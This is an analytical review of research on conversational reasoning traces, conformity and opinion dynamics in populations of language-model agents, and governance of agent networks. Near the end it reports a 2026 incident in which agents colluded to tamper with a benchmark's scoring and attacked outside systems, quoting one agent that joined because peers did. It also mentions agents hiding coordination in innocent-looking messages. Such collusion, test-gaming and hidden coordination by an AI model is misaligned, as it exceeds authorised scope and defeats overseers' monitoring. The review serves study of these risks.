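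The judge's third task was to divide each trace among distinct perspectives and describe their personalities. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives, including one that proposed bold wording and one that objected to any change of meaning. On average, it found about 2.9 perspectives in the traces of reasoning models and 1.4 in those of other models, according to estimates in *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed LessWrong review.

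These counts depend heavily on the judge's instructions, which list words like "wait" and "but", corrections, and moves from calculating to checking as signs of a new perspective. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill, says "wait" and adds it up again could therefore count as two people. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many voices the judge would find in a text by one person. Transcripts of individuals solving problems aloud would be a useful check.

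### Does the conversation improve the answers?

Reasoning models were about 26 percentage points more accurate, and in a statistical model of the traces, 7 of these points come directly from conversational behaviors and roles. The details fit the idea of a productive debate less well, since each additional perspective shift or conflict is associated with 0.6 points lower accuracy, and the largest contribution comes from positive roles, mostly expressions of agreement. Reasoning models have about four more of these per trace, each worth 2 points, for a total of 8 points, compared with 7 for all conversational behaviors and roles combined.

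Agreement may well result from success, since a model that has just found the right answer has more reason to write "Yes, that makes sense". The negative figures could also be misleading, because hard problems produce both more changes of approach and more mistakes. This analysis adjusts for length but apparently not for difficulty. Two experiments offer better evidence about cause and effect.

The first experiment used a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and chose a feature that responds to words like "Oh!", which signal surprise or realization in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Strengthening the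 feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. All four conversational behaviors became more frequent, and the model compared its result with the target about six more times per puzzle.

In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Normally it stopped after a few lines and submitted an expression containing numbers it hadn't been given. With the feature strengthened, it tried one combination after another, often starting with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). This looks as much like persistence as like conversation. Persistence helps in Countdown because each attempt can be checked with simple arithmetic. Strengthening the feature may also have triggered the whole style of long, self-correcting reasoning that the small model had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The LessWrong review makes a similar point, that some unknown process could be producing both the dialogue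 and the better reasoning.

Two further results limit how much of the gain can be attributed to conversation itself. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only 4.2 points more than strengthening randomly chosen features of other kinds. Weakening the surprise feature reduced conversational behavior, but accuracy fell only to 23.8 percent, so the model's ordinary performance on these puzzles depended little on it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by some of the same researchers, claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage on hard problems, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

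### Training for accuracy alone

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no prior instruction training, on Countdown. Correct answers made up 90 percent of the reward and correct formatting the rest, so the model got no reward for conversation. In 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Questions and conflicts became more frequent, but reconciliation hardly increased. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined as the model needed fewer of them, which one would expect of a search technique.

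In the paper's example of two emerging personas, from step 120, one voice tries to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44, and the other comments on the failures. After eight attempts, the second voice suggests that the puzzle may be impossible. The puzzle has a solution, 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14, so a second voice can evidently be present without contributing much.

Before this training, the researchers also trained one group of models on dialogues between several characters and another group on single-voice solutions to the same problems.

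| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after single-voice solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two groups of Qwen models ended up with almost the same accuracy, but the Llama models did not. The LessWrong review considers this comparison perhaps the strongest evidence in the paper because, according to the review, only the format differed. However, the content differed too. In one printed dialogue, a character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers by claiming that 2 and 7 share a factor, and another character corrects the mistake. The single-voice solution to the same problem contains no mistake. The instructions for generating the dialogues also mentioned that disagreement can be helpful. Models in the dialogue group therefore saw examples of recovering from errors,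 which could explain their faster progress even if the number of characters made no difference.

Initial training on dialogues about Countdown also helped models learn to identify false political claims, a very different task. But the researchers compared these models only with models that had no initial training on Countdown, so single-voice solutions might have helped just as much.

### Perspectives or subagents?

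Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The LessWrong review lists three possibilities that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech help it reason. It may contain internal representations of several reasoning entities that really exchange ideas. Or it may combine several hypotheses internally, and the resulting text just happens to sound like a conversation.

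Later work mostly favors the explanation based on useful patterns. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers seven model families and finds self-correction in roughly 21 to 55 percent of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3 to 15 percent from other models. Hypothesis testing and admissions of uncertainty also increased, while planning changed little on two of the main benchmarks. The paper broadly replicates the change in behavior on more models, but describes it without assuming an internal conversation. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), the word "wait" has two uses, both ordinary steps in checking one's work. It usually introduces a reconsideration when it comes before a jump in the model's probability for its answer, and a double-check when it comes after.

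Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models most directly, in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* They defined eight reasoning personas, such as a planner, a verifier and an arbiter that commits to an answer. For each persona, they found a direction in the model's internal activity by comparing responses to prompts that encouraged the persona with responses to prompts that discouraged it. They then tracked all eight directions while four open models answered multiple-choice questions.

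The internal activity matched the text only weakly. In two of the four models, a fixed ranking of the personas by how common they were predicted which persona a paragraph expressed better than the internal activity did. The persona directions helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than random directions did. They also overlapped so much that the eight personas amounted to between two and four independent directions. Steering the models toward helpful personas at particular stages raised accuracy slightly in three models and lowered it from 53.0 to 38.5 percent in the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues warn against reading their personas as discrete agents, and these results give little support for that reading.

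*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the criteria that philosophers have proposed for finding a mind in a language model, which can also help identify a real subagent. They include persistence, at least through a conversation, coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and whether attributing those beliefs and desires predicts behavior, much as in Dennett's test. A voice that objects to one line of algebra and never returns does badly on all of these. The broadly "evil" persona that can appear after training on insecure code is a better candidate, because it affects behavior in many unrelated settings. Even this persona may be a disposition of the whole model rather than one part pursuing its goal against others. The pooling theorems don't help to decide which it is, since they allow almost any persona to count as a component.

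### Experiments that could tell them apart

A fair test of the conversational format would use four sets of training examples, all equally long and solving the same problems. Two sets would use a single voice and two would use several, and one set of each kind would include mistakes that the voices then correct. If dialogue is a learned format for checking work, a single voice that corrects itself should help as much as several voices that correct each other. If the exchange between characters itself helps, dialogues should keep their advantage.

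Even clear evidence that dialogue helps wouldn't show that the characters have goals. To test for goals, researchers would need a situation in which part of the model could gain at the expense of the whole. They could first find an internal feature that accompanies a doubting voice, then give the model a series of problems and let it choose how to divide a fixed budget of checks among them. One option could be to give up two checks on the current problem in exchange for three on later problems that are too easy to need checking. If the feature is only part of a checking routine, strengthening it should increase doubt about the current problem and make the model reluctant to give up the two checks. If the feature belongs to a subagent that wants influence, strengthening it should make the model accept the exchange, even though accuracy suffers.

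A single success could still be coincidence or role-play. The preference would have to persist when the wording changes and appear in tasks where no character speaks. As with welfare gaps, researchers should also try the test on a model with known subagents, in this case ones trained to have different goals.

### Better reasoning and better behavior

Almost all of this research measures accuracy. An internal critic that finds errors in a proof could also find errors in a plan to deceive someone, so more debate doesn't automatically make a model safer.

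*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compares open models with their written reasoning turned on and off. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, 70 to 97 percent of prompts led to the same safety outcome either way. No model became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted toward refusing. The model's early internal state often already reveals the decision, which suggests that the reasoning that follows is sometimes closer to justification than to deliberation. The paper acknowledges that some requests are clear enough to need no deliberation. It also examines reasoning in general rather than conversational reasoning.

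Training for accuracy could even remove a useful persona. In one of the models that Herrmann and colleagues studied, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was activity at the very end in the direction of the "monitor", the persona that tracks progress and notices confusion. A developer who wanted higher scores might try to suppress that activity. But a model that is still uncertain when it finishes can warn its user, and Herrmann and colleagues note that suppressing self-checking could be harmful when the stakes are high.

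Researchers could use the surprise feature for a simple test of how conversational reasoning affects safety. They could strengthen the feature while a model handles harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and tasks that it can pass by cheating. If conversational reasoning improves judgment, the model should refuse more of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones, and it should cheat less. If conversational reasoning only makes the model more persistent, cheating might increase.

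## Populations of language-model agents and the physics of magnets

In a group of chatbots, each member is a separate copy that answers on its own, so researchers don't have to decide where one agent ends and the next begins, as they do when looking for subagents inside a single model. They can also choose how many members there are, what each one sees and what the group believes at the start. This has let them test quantitatively what Steinhardt argued mostly by analogy, that parts can behave well alone but badly together.

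### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models form conventions without having them imposed. They used the *naming game*, in which a program picks two agents at random each turn, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its own last five turns. Its instructions don't mention a wider population, and it is rewarded only for matching its current partner.

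In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters. With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on a single letter, and three of the four did so within 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference.

A game with only two letters, Q and M, shows where such a preference comes from. On its first turn, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which could easily be chance. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. But agents did not treat the two letters equally after longer histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third turn, agents picked M about 56 percent of the time overall, and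 matches then reinforced that lead.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can appear when individuals have none. That is true when the agents' memories are empty, but each agent has the lopsided responses, and a tester could find them by giving one agent every possible history. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two names and five remembered turns, there are 1,365 possible histories, and they recorded how likely a model was to choose each name after each one. Simulations using these records closely matched groups of real models, so the group's behavior can be predicted from its members if someone measures how they respond to one another.

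Flint and colleagues also used the records to simulate populations too large to run directly. A name that gets a lucky start can win in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, and if a large group agrees at all, the same name wins every time. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 percent of runs when they were small and in all runs when they were large. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a few dozen agents may not show what a large deployment would do.

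In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the agents may only be reproducing their training data. Social scientists have studied such games for decades, so that data probably includes their results. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. Many also predicted that the population would converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the group's bias differ from model to model, which memorized findings can't easily explain.

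The reply is convincing about the bias, since knowing the game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. It is not convincing about the agreement, because that knowledge could lead an agent to stick with a match. The dispute also matters less for safety than for social science, because the agents that companies deploy will have been trained on the same papers and may also converge because they recognize the situation.

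Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a population holds a convention. Once all the agents had settled on one name, the researchers added agents that always used the other and looked for the smallest share that would convert the rest. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent. With language models, it ranged from 2 percent, or about one agent in 48, to 67 percent. A consensus was easier to overturn if it was on the name that tended to lose when populations started without a convention. With Llama 3.1, a consensus on that name collapsed even when no opposing agents were added.

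### Following the majority without a reward

The naming game rewards agents for agreeing, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that reward in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. In their experiment, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 agents with their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents exchange no arguments, have no memory, and don't see their own previous opinion. De Marzo and colleagues tried nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as "open borders" and "closed borders", and a few trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs".

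One number, m, describes the state of the group. It is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. If 35 of the 50 agents hold the first opinion and 15 the second, m is 0.4. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when all the agents agree.

Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 35 agents started with the second opinion, some runs ended with the first and some with the second. When 45 did, the group almost always stayed with the second. De Marzo and colleagues call it *collective misalignment* when a group settles on the opinion opposite to the one it reaches from an even start. It didn't happen with every pair or model. Gemma groups always settled on "renewable energy" over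 "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split, and groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never settled this way on the gender pair.

To explain the difference, they measured how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion at each value of m. Nearly all models and pairs fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number h is the agent's bias. An agent with h = 0.2 prefers the first opinion and is undecided only when 60 percent of the others hold the second (m = −0.2). The number β measures conformity. When 60 percent of the others hold the first opinion, an agent with no bias chooses it with a probability of 50 percent if β = 0, about 60 percent if β = 1, and 69 percent if β = 2. An agent with β = 1 therefore roughly copies the proportions it sees, while an agent with a higher β exaggerates small majorities.

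Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom in the model points up or down. It feels a pull toward the average direction of all the atoms, m, and a pull from an outside magnetic field, h. Its energy is −(m + h) if it points up and m + h if it points down. Heat makes the atoms flip at random, and the probability of each direction is proportional to exp(−β × energy), where β is one divided by the temperature. The probability of pointing up is therefore

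e^(β(m + h)) ÷ (e^(β(m + h)) + e^(−β(m + h)))

which is another way of writing P(m). It is also the Boltzmann rule that alignment researchers use to infer people's utilities from their choices, with m + h as the utility of the first opinion and −(m + h) as the utility of the second.

The model assumes that every unit affects every other. This describes the agents in this experiment, who each see all the others, better than it describes atoms in a real magnet, which mostly respond to their neighbors. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of behavior that rise smoothly with the size of the majority, so the match is little evidence of what happens inside a language model. The model is useful because it lets researchers apply a century of results about magnets to groups of agents.

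### When a group can stay stuck

One of these results gives the exact condition under which a group can remain on the opinion it leans against. Count the first opinion as +1 and the second as −1. The average opinion of an agent that has just updated is then 2P − 1, which equals tanh β(m + h). If this is higher than m, the group moves toward the first opinion, and if it is lower, toward the second. The group can come to rest only where

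m = tanh β(m + h)

Suppose h is positive, so the group leans toward the first opinion. To find out whether it can rest with a majority for the second, replace m by −x, where x is positive, and solve for h:

h = x − artanh(x) ÷ β

Here artanh is the function that undoes tanh. The equation gives the bias at which a majority of size x against the group's leaning would exactly hold steady. For β = 2, it gives these values:

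| Share of agents holding the disfavored opinion | x | Bias h at which the group can rest there |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.145 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| 85% | 0.71 | 0.266 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.164 |

The bias rises to a peak and then falls. A group with a bias above the peak has nowhere to rest on the disfavored side, so it always drifts back. The peak is where the slope of the equation, 1 − 1/(β(1 − x²)), equals zero, which gives x = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this into the equation gives the largest bias that still allows the group to get stuck:

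h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) ÷ β

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. It is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. If β is 1 or less, there is no limit to calculate, because agents that don't exaggerate majorities can't hold a group away from its own preference. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which adapts magnet models to debates, has the same threshold. Without bias, a group of conformists settles on one option only if conformity is above 1.

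In a group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, which is inside the limit, the share of agents with the favored opinion settles at about 6 percent if it starts below about 29 percent. If it starts above that threshold, it climbs to about 99 percent. The 6 percent state is *metastable*, meaning that it lasts for a long time even though another state is favored. In a finite group, an unlikely run of independent choices could still move the group out of this state.

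De Marzo and colleagues plotted every pair of opinions by its β and h. The share of pairs in the region where a group can get stuck was more than 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The last two, which the paper calls Gemini and ChatGPT, are small, fast models, and the researchers ran them with reasoning off or at a minimum. Models that reason before they answer might conform more or less.

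They tested the theory on 20 randomly chosen pairs for each of the nine models, running each pair ten times with 95 percent of the agents starting on the disfavored side. The calculated boundary separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. This was a real prediction because β and h came from individual answers, not from watching groups evolve. However, the runs used the same prompt as the measurements, so they test the mathematics more than how agents behave elsewhere.

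Further checks varied the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the group size, from 20 to 500 agents. The S-shape appeared in every check. Some pairs crossed the boundary when the wording changed, so the figures of 60 and 30 percent depend partly on the prompt. Larger groups had weaker biases and equal or stronger conformity, which makes them at least as likely to get stuck as groups of 50. Larger models also tended to conform more than smaller ones of the same family, but the effect was strong in only one of three families.

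### When outside pressure ends

A magnet stays magnetized after the field that magnetized it is gone, and a group of agents can likewise keep an opinion after the agents that caused it leave. Suppose β = 2, h = 0.2 and all 50 agents hold the favored opinion. Then 35 agents that always hold the other opinion join. The favored opinion still leads by 50 to 35, but the smaller lead means that each of the 50 agents now chooses it with a probability of only 82 percent. If they all update together, about 41 still hold it after one round, then 33, 24, 14 and 6 after the next four. If the 35 fixed agents then leave, support for the favored opinion is well below the 29 percent needed to recover, so the group keeps the disfavored opinion. With h = 0.3, the group would also give way, but it would drift back once the fixed agents left.

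De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes in Gemma. On the gender pair, 35 fixed agents changed the group's opinion, and the change lasted after they left. On the pair "renewable energy" and "non-renewable energy", 225 fixed agents changed the opinion of 50 ordinary ones, but the group returned to renewable energy after the fixed agents left. The agents have no memory in this experiment, so the past affects them only through the list of current opinions, which each agent reads before it answers.

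According to the abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause such a shift. In the example De Marzo and colleagues plot, the fixed agents made up 41 percent of the enlarged group, which isn't small. For some pairs, however, they report that the number needed was below 10 percent of the ordinary agents. The theory predicted the measured thresholds fairly well. The threshold varies a great deal with the opinion and the model, so a single figure would overstate it in some cases and understate it in others.

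### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

"Misaligned" here means only that the group goes against the model's own leaning. If a model prefers coffee, 50 agents stuck on "tea" are misaligned. If a model had a harmful leaning, a group that followed it would count as aligned, and conformity might protect people by keeping the group on the opposite answer. People disagree about most of the 100 pairs, so neither answer in those pairs can serve as the correct one.

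The experiments by De Marzo and colleagues support the claim that a visible majority can override a mild preference. This is narrower than their conclusion that "individual-level alignment provides no guarantee of collective safety", since none of the agents had to refuse a dangerous request or take an action with consequences. The difference may matter because, in their theory, the limit h_c is always below 1, however conformist the agents are, so a group whose bias is 1 or more can never get stuck. Good safety training might well give a model a bias that large against, for example, helping to build a weapon. Developers would learn much more from measuring h for such behavior than for political opinions.

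De Marzo and colleagues inferred the bias h from answers that agents gave while seeing the list of opinions, so h is also not quite an individual trait. In the naming game, a model's first choice on its own can differ from the one it favors in a group. A proper test of "aligned alone, misaligned together" would start by asking each agent privately.

Each agent has to pick one of two labels and has little to go on except the other agents' choices, because it can't hear their reasons, check facts or recall why it held its earlier view. A person who knew only how 49 colleagues had voted might copy them too. The researchers also created the initial majorities themselves. In a real deployment, something else would have to produce the first wrong majority, such as a false report that many agents read at once. Replacing the underlying model could also produce one, if the new version leaned the other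 way but inherited the opinions its predecessor had posted.

### Groups with neighbors, arguments and networks

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found nearly the opposite. Copies of three small models were placed on a square grid. Each saw only whether its four neighbors had answered "yes" or "no", then said which of the two words it would like to have. The groups often agreed, but mainly because the copies shared a preference for one of the words. In Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, the fitted influence of each neighbor was about 0.35 and the bias about 2.8. By that fit, an agent whose four neighbors all said "no" would still say "yes" about 94 percent of the time.

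This doesn't contradict the Curie-Weiss theory. In De Marzo and colleagues' units, De Nobili's figures give a β of about 1.4 and a bias of about 2, which is far above the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck. The two experiments fall in different parts of the same diagram, and neither shows which part a given deployment is in.

De Nobili concludes that taking the majority answer from several agents helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. If three agents are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, so two of the three are redundant. Strong conformity would have a similar effect, since an agent that adopts the others' answer adds no evidence.

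The most realistic of these studies is *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford. It ran more than 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona and gave reasons for its view in the messages it exchanged with others. The connections between agents were either friendly or unfriendly. The groups discussed either mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds.

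El and colleagues then tried to predict each agent's answer in the next round. Their score weights changes of opinion as heavily as non-changes, so guessing gets about 50 percent. The Curie-Weiss version, in which every agent responds to the group's average opinion, scored between 54 and 74 percent. A version with a network but only one strength of influence scored close to 50 percent for some language models. The best version gave friendly and unfriendly connections different strengths and scored between 75 and 86 percent. It also worked fairly well on a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Conformity to the average is therefore a rough approximation when agents have different personas and contacts.

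The results also make conformity look less harmful. On mathematics problems, wrong majorities became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong, and agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. On political statements, groups drifted to the political right more often than to the left. Repeated runs of an identical group often ended differently, so the model is better at predicting how common each kind of outcome will be than at predicting what one group will do.

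*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded responses from the naming game to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks, up to twelve times as long, and in rare cases a different name won. For example, GPT-4o populations almost always settled on "she" rather than "he" when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had only four fixed partners, "he" won 71 percent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000.

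The network also affects how easily a convention can be overturned. In the most unequal networks, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if their positions were random and 35 percent if they held the least connected ones. A test in which every agent meets every other can't detect this difference, because all positions are equal. Such tests also tend to overstate how robust a population is, although not always. For the name that GPT-4o prefers, the threshold fell from 17 percent to 12 when each agent had four random partners, while for Llama it rose from 24 percent to 31.

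A convention can also be robust against one rival and fragile against another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the thresholds for switching between every pair of names in several sets. With one pair of emotion words, a DeepSeek population switched one way under pressure from 3 percent of its agents, but switching back took more than 63 percent. Some populations were much easier to move through an intermediate convention than directly. Fewer than 10 percent of two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, but the existence of such routes means that resistance to one challenger doesn't establish that a convention is secure.

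All these thresholds depend on how long the researchers wait. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates simple agents that follow the local majority, without language models, and lets the committed ones move around the network. In many set-ups the committed minority always won eventually, and only the time it took varied. If deployed agents run for months, a threshold measured in a short experiment could overstate how large a minority is needed to overturn a convention.

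Shymanski and colleagues chose simple rules partly because they consider simulations with language models unreliable, citing reviews that found such agents inconsistent and biased. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) lists related findings, including that models' opinions differ from those of many American demographic groups and that agents told to argue for a view drift back toward the model's own. These are good reasons not to use chatbots as a stand-in for the public, but they are weaker objections to studying the chatbots themselves. Inconsistency is still a problem in that case, because a threshold measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

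### Moltbook

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to observe a large population of agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network modeled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzes the network's first eight months, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

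Much of the activity on Moltbook looks like that on a human forum. A few posts attract enormous discussions while most get little attention, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. One difference is that upvotes grow more slowly than comments. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Popular discussions also grow wider rather than deeper, because most agents reply to the original post or to a comment near the top.

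Some communities on the site seem to enforce their own norms. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most have recognizable kinds of post, and that agents complain when a post breaks the pattern. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), instructions to do something risky were more likely than other instructions to draw replies that enforced a norm. This is mildly encouraging, but the study examined only what agents wrote, not whether anyone followed the instructions.

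The objection about training data applies fully here. Language models were trained on a great deal of Reddit text, so they may imitate it on a site that copies Reddit's design. The agents are also less independent than their number suggests. Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. The number of active agents has also fallen, from about 124,000 a week at launch to less than a tenth of that. None of these studies measured conformity, so they don't show whether any community on Moltbook is stuck on a view it would not have reached from an even start.

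A case inside OpenAI is more relevant to safety. Passaro and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is apparently the incident in which OpenAI found, in its review, that agents adopted goals from one another.

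The messages could show whether conformity played a part. Investigators could estimate how likely an agent was to join the scheme after seeing a given share of the others join, and compare this with how often agents working alone on the same benchmark tried to cheat. If agents seldom cheated alone but usually joined once many others had, their interaction caused much of the harm. If most would have cheated anyway, the fault was already in the individual model, and the group mainly supplied more agents to carry out the scheme.

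## Networks, markets and institutions as the thing to be aligned

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) describes an agent in the OpenAI incident that went along with the scheme after noting that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task. The agent wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One note doesn't show how many agents would have cheated alone. But if a group can change what its members do, aligning the members one at a time leaves part of the problem unsolved, so several proposals aim to align the group itself.

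*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, and conflict happens when they want different things. Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high in the German retail gasoline market. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.

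### General intelligence without a general agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis builds on Drexler's idea of AI as a collection of services.

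In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyze the trends. Agent A then combines the results into the report.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that frontier models are expensive and most tasks don't need one. Suppose a general model would charge $10 for the report, and the four specialists would charge $6 in total but hand over work four times. The specialists get the job if each handover costs $0.50 in fees and mistakes, which brings their total to $8, but lose it if each costs $1.50, which brings their total to $12. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect the network to grow as standard protocols make it easier for agents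 to find and pay each other. Developers also create specialists unintentionally, because the software they build around a model for one field often makes it worse at others.

Since nobody would have built the whole network, it might become generally capable without anyone noticing. This could happen slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. If the network hired people for narrow tasks but set its own objectives, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

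The paper suggests several signs to look for. The network would routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. New collaborations would produce new abilities at an increasing rate. Some agents would form stable, closely connected clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

The first sign is hard to establish because a group usually has more time, memory and tools than any one member. A fair test would give a single agent the same total resources. A network could also show all of the signs without having goals of its own, because they concern only what it can do. Researchers would therefore also need something like the test by Jørgensen and colleagues, which checks whether a single decision-maker could stand in for the group.

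### Governing agents through a market

Tomašev and colleagues want such agents to work inside designed markets whose rules limit contact with the outside world and make harmful behavior expensive. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because the duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Circuit breakers would pause trading when activity became abnormal, as they do on stock exchanges.

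Agents would also pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if they were caught cheating. The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on how often an overseer detects it. Suppose an agent could gain $50 by cheating and would keep the money unless caught. If the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed $200 to make cheating unprofitable on average, because 0.8 × 50 equals 0.2 × 200. If the overseer catches one in fifty, the deposit must exceed $2,450.

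Market design is one of four layers of defense in the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, along with safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. If each layer missed one harmful act in ten and the failures were independent, only one act in 10,000 would get past all four. If every layer relied on the same AI model and missed the same acts, one in ten would get through. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme needs the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated, and the evidence Kolt and colleagues collected on linked failures suggests this will be hard to achieve.

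Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for a safety certificate. The market is also valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out.

The paper's most attractive claim is that a network may be easier to govern than a single mind, because regulators can watch transactions more easily than they can read thoughts. This is true only if the important interactions go through the market. OpenAI's agents communicated across environments that were supposed to be separate, and Großmann cites experiments in which agents hid coordination inside innocent-looking messages.

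### Ten thousand copies of one model

Tomašev and colleagues assumed that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities, and noted that most models could not reliably do software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models have since become much stronger, but large teams of agents have also done some of the most impressive work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

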